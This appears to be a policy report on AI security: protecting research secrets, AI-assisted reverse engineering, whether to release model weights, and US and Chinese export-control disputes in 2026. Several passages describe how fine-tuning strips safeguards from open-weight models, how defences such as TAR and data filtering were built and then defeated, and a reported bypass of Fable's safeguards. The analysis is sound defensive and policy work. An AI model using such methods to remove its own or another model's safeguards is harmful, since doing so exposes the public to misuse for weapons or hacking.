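The RAND study sets out five security levels for methods, matched to the same five classes of attacker as its levels for weights. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person access only to the parts of the research they need.

The first level relies on ordinary measures such as password rules and disk encryption. The second introduces security training for staff and informal compartmentalisation. The third, meant to defend against criminal gangs and insiders, adds formal access lists, monitoring of staff behaviour and a ban on using personal devices for AI research. At the fourth, a company would shield rooms against radio signals, restrict foreign travel and allow remote work only from approved places. At the fifth, it would keep the most sensitive work in isolated buildings, possibly with living quarters on site, and let no one work in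 more than one of the top compartments.

That last rule is particularly hard on AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts largely agreed that strong protection against states was necessary and would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether it was worth the disruption. The study doesn't measure the lost productivity, so a company has no figure to compare with the value of its secrets.

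That value also varies widely. A stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though a thief without them could sell it to someone who has them. Some methods give their inventor only a few weeks' advantage before someone else finds them, while others may stay valuable for years. Hardware limits won't always prevent rediscovery either. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that some innovations take very few computing operations to develop, although testing them may still require many chips at once. Strict secrecy makes most sense for methods that are hard to guess from the product and expensive to rediscover.

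### AI-assisted reverse engineering

AI is also making it easier to figure out how a finished product works. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Choksi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the law has generally allowed reverse engineering because it was slow and needed experts, which gave inventors time to profit before copies appeared. AI agents are removing that delay.

SRE-Bench gives a model standard tools and compiled programs it hasn't seen before. GPT-5.5 fully solved 4% of the tasks. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 56.9% at about $13.50 per program, despite refusing some. Without its safeguards, it solved 88.0% on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. A single developer also used groups of agents to reconstruct 99% of the functions in a Call of Duty game in about three months. Enthusiasts took nearly two years to do similar work on an older Zelda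 game.

Copying a program from its behaviour alone is harder. PhotoCraft, an imitation of Adobe Photoshop built without Adobe's code, matched the original on 146 of 170 test files after about two weeks, but its makers rated it only 25–35% ready for daily professional use.

These findings apply directly to the ordinary software around a trained model. If a developer gives customers a compiled program that runs its model, agents may be able to recover the program's design cheaply. This makes informal code obfuscation, which ARCHES suggested might deter copying, much less useful. The findings don't carry over directly to the model's weights. A decompiler can recover something like a program's source code, but weights are produced by training and have no source code to recover. They may reveal parts of the model's design, but they don't contain a readable account of how the developer trained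 it.

Hosting a model on a server hides even the surrounding software from users. Mandel and colleagues explain that sending requests to a server shows what a service does but not how it does it. A copier can use a language model's answers to train a copy (distillation), but must pay for that training and also write the code.

AI may erode secrecy more by finding the same methods independently. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes on more research into algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. A rival with good enough research agents could then rediscover a method without any contact with the company that kept it secret.

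## Should model weights be released to everyone?

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the controls that hosting provides. It cannot see what people do with the model on their own machines or recall the copies if it later finds a problem. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that access rules and filters on inputs and outputs do not work on someone who holds the weights.

The safeguards trained into a model are released with it, but they don't last. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) noted in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a handful of fine-tuning steps, each a slight adjustment of the weights, can undo ordinary safeguards.

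Running a large model still takes powerful hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. They would take up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each, far more than a personal computer can hold in memory. Most people who want to run their own copy of K3 therefore have to rent cloud computers, and a criminal group can rent them too.

### How far open models trail closed ones

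Within a day of its release, K3 became the first Chinese model to top a widely watched leaderboard for building web pages, replacing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). But the leaderboard covers only one skill, and even Mike Masnick, a technology writer who defends open models, judged K3 not quite as good as the leading closed models.

Broader estimates use different measures. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* put the best open-weight models about 15% behind closed ones in performance in early 2026. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) put the lag at six to twelve months. In July 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since K3 came out, so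 a lag of some months is a reasonable estimate for December 2026. Unless developers stop publishing their best work, an open-weight model will probably be able to do anything a closed model can do today, including anything dangerous, within about a year.

### Can a released model be made hard to misuse?

Tamirisa and colleagues tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Their method, called TAR, first adds an ordinary safeguard to a model. It then repeatedly simulates an attack on the model, checks how dangerous the result is, and adjusts the original weights so that the attack would have failed. Training looks for weights θ that minimise

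λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and E is the average over many such attacks. L_TR is small if the attacked model still lacks the dangerous ability, and L_retain is small if the unattacked model still does everything else well. The two λs set how much weight each loss gets.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When the researchers tried to make the attacker's training go as badly as possible, the model learned to spoil the first few steps, and the attacker soon recovered. Training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about dangerous material worked better, and the effect lasted through the whole simulated attack.

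TAR was tested against as many as 26 attacks, many of them unlike those used in training. The test questions covered biology, chemistry and hacking, and were a proxy for weapons knowledge but contained none. TAR resisted hundreds of fine-tuning steps and did much better than 12 earlier safeguards. It was not designed to stop an attacker who could afford a large part of the original training, since they could train a model without safeguards anyway.

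O'Brien and colleagues report, however, that two other groups later found TAR struggled against fine-tuning, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. A newer method, SEAM, tries to make harmful fine-tuning backfire on the attacker. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested TAR and SEAM and found that neither reliably withstands simple attacks. Attackers have a lasting advantage because the developer must anticipate every attack before release, while attackers can keep trying new ones on a private copy for years.

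O'Brien and colleagues instead kept dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start by filtering its training data. They flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, which left about 92% of documents unflagged. A small language model could then review the rest and restore harmless ones, but the strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

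"Deep Ignorance" trained several models of 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. The filtered models knew much less about the removed topics and performed just as well on other topics. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biological text, over ten times more than safeguards added after training withstood.

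That is a large improvement, but 300 million tokens is only about one 1,800th of what the models were trained on. Nobody has shown that the same ratio would apply to a model that cost $100 million to train, but if it did, the attack would cost around $55,000. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them in a document, and no defence in the study withstood attacks that combined this with fine-tuning. Filtering suits knowledge that a model has little other use for, so it would be much harder to apply to hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming.

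OpenAI tested how dangerous its gpt-oss models could become before releasing them in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The fine-tuned models were still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. In biology, gpt-oss added at most a little to what people could already do with other open-weight models.

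A test like this doesn't rely on safeguards that an attacker can remove, but it can only clear a model that is too weak to be very dangerous. Attackers may also later find better ways to fine-tune the same weights. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no public sign that leading open-weight developers were thoroughly testing their models with the safeguards removed.

Amodei has described modular training, in which a model is trained in separable parts, as a promising way to make open models safer, citing research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio. But the defences published so far make misuse harder without reliably preventing it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes tiers of release, with each model's openness depending on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety.

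### The arguments for and against release

The most careful argument for release is about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that critics should show that a model helps with something harmful more than a web search or a closed model would, and that existing defences would be inadequate. It found that most studies of misuse had not done this.

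R Street Institute's *Model Panic* applies similar reasoning to Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that found hundreds of security flaws in the Firefox browser in 2026. The paper asks whether restricting access to one supplier controls an ability, or only determines who can get it easily and who has to look elsewhere.

Release also has benefits that hosting can't fully match. Outside researchers can examine the weights directly, and a hospital can run a model without sending patients' records to another company. A business that builds on an open model doesn't have to worry that its supplier will raise prices or withdraw the product. Closed models have security problems too, since people can steal or misuse them and outsiders may never learn of it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open models are not inherently less secure.

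The case for restricting release is that it is permanent, while models' abilities keep growing. Seger and colleagues accepted in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that releasing most models does more good than harm, but argued that some future models may be too dangerous to release.

Marginal risk assessments can also understate the total risk if evaluators compare each new model only with the last one. If ten releases in a row each make an attack 5% more likely to succeed, no single release looks important, but together they raise the chance of success by 63%.

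Concern about hacking supports arguments on both sides. A criminal can download an open model, but might also get access to a closed one through a reseller, as the companies that distilled Claude did, so hosting a model instead of releasing its weights doesn't keep every attacker out.

On the other hand, an open model can add harm even if it only makes familiar attacks cheaper, because an attacker could then target more organisations, and many of them don't follow good security practice.

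Waiting for evidence of misuse before restricting release is a much worse policy for biological weapons than for hacking. A software company can often fix a flaw within days, whereas Amodei argues that defending against an engineered virus would take years even in the best case. A single successful biological attack could also do enormous damage. The case for restricting release is strongest for models that could give someone substantial help with such a weapon once their safeguards were removed, and weak for the far larger number that could not.

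### The American dispute of 2026

K3's success turned this argument into a political dispute. On 21 July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction foreign developers that copied American models. Two days later Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of using distillation to train K3. The Commerce Department had already considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). That would have stopped American companies from using their models without a licence.

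Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 25 original signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They acknowledged that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they opposed a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also asked policymakers not to treat all distillation as theft.

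OpenAI and Google signed a few days later, but Anthropic did not. Amodei explained why in a statement Anthropic published that month. He wrote that the company had never supported a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous abilities are "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals or foreign armies. He called instead for tighter limits on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputed the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought testing should settle the question.

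Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, was unconvinced and accused the company in his headline of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". He argued that distillation is a form of learning, much like Anthropic's own training on other people's writing, and that restrictions would leave the world building on foreign software. He also doubted the accusation against Moonshot, because Fable 5 had been available only briefly before K3 appeared.

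Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia, which organised the letter, sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while Anthropic sells access to closed models and has never released an open one. Amodei's most important condition is testing. If the tests measured what a model could do after someone removed its safeguards, a dangerous open model would fail, while an equally capable hosted model might pass. This would effectively ban the release of dangerous open models, but each ban would be based on evidence about that model.

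The US government has been slower to act than its threats suggested. In August, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) noted that the US had no legal tools for regulating published weights. At the end of October, legal writers were still discussing a licensing system for weights as something the country might adopt. Amodei said that testing would have to be worldwide to work, which would require China's agreement. In September, the US and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

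### Why export law struggles with published weights

The government had already shown that it could quickly stop a hosted model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) described the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

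The order followed a test in which someone got around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the bypass could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. The department lifted the order on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

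It is unclear whether the order was lawful. American export rules cover technology as well as goods, and they treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Sending someone unpublished weights fits that description well, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering their questions through a hosted service fits it poorly, because the user never receives the weights, the architecture or the code.

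US export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as an export, even though a skilled person can reverse-engineer it. This weakens the argument, which the government might make, that remote access to a model is an export because a user could distil the model from its answers. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover it.

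Published weights are harder for the government to control, both legally and practically. Export rules generally exempt material that is already public. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of advanced models on the control list but kept this exemption. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the administration's reasoning that the benefits of open weights "currently outweigh the risks". The exemption let developers avoid the controls by publishing their models, and CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that this gave other countries a reason to favour open release. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

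Even a rule without that exemption would have to take effect before publication, because nobody can switch off a model once thousands of people have downloaded its weights. The June order worked, despite its doubtful legal basis, because a single company could switch the models off.

### Are weights speech?

A law that required permission to publish weights would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, sued the US government over export rules that stopped him from publishing the source code of an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled for him because programmers use source code to express ideas to each other. The court later withdrew that opinion and the government settled, but other courts have adopted similar reasoning.

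Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights differ from research papers and readable code because even an expert can't read billions of numbers and understand what they mean, and because their main purpose is to control what a computer does. On this view, the government could restrict a model's weights, while the First Amendment would still protect papers and readable code about the model. He allows for exceptions, such as someone who publishes weights as a political protest.

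An opposing essay in Lawfare argues that language models are pure speech because of how developers make them and the material they use. If so, courts would demand a very strong justification for any restriction. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question open and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system from the start.

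### Other countries' reliance on open models

The June order gave people outside the United States a practical reason to want open weights. The next day the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, advertising it as a model any company could download regardless of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government followed with a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana promised leading abilities without the risk of export controls. Another Lawfare essay describes all three as responses to the order.

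Choosing Chinese models may only replace one dependency with another. In October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers putting models that contain restricted technology on computers overseas, but it exempts hosted access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, the kind of access that the June order cut off. It also exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

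CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described the draft as a possible shift in China's long-standing support for open models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argued that Beijing was showing it could cut off the supply of open models without yet doing so, and that a cutoff would most hurt start-ups and research institutions abroad. They could keep using the models they had already downloaded, but those models would soon fall behind, and few of them could afford to train a replacement.
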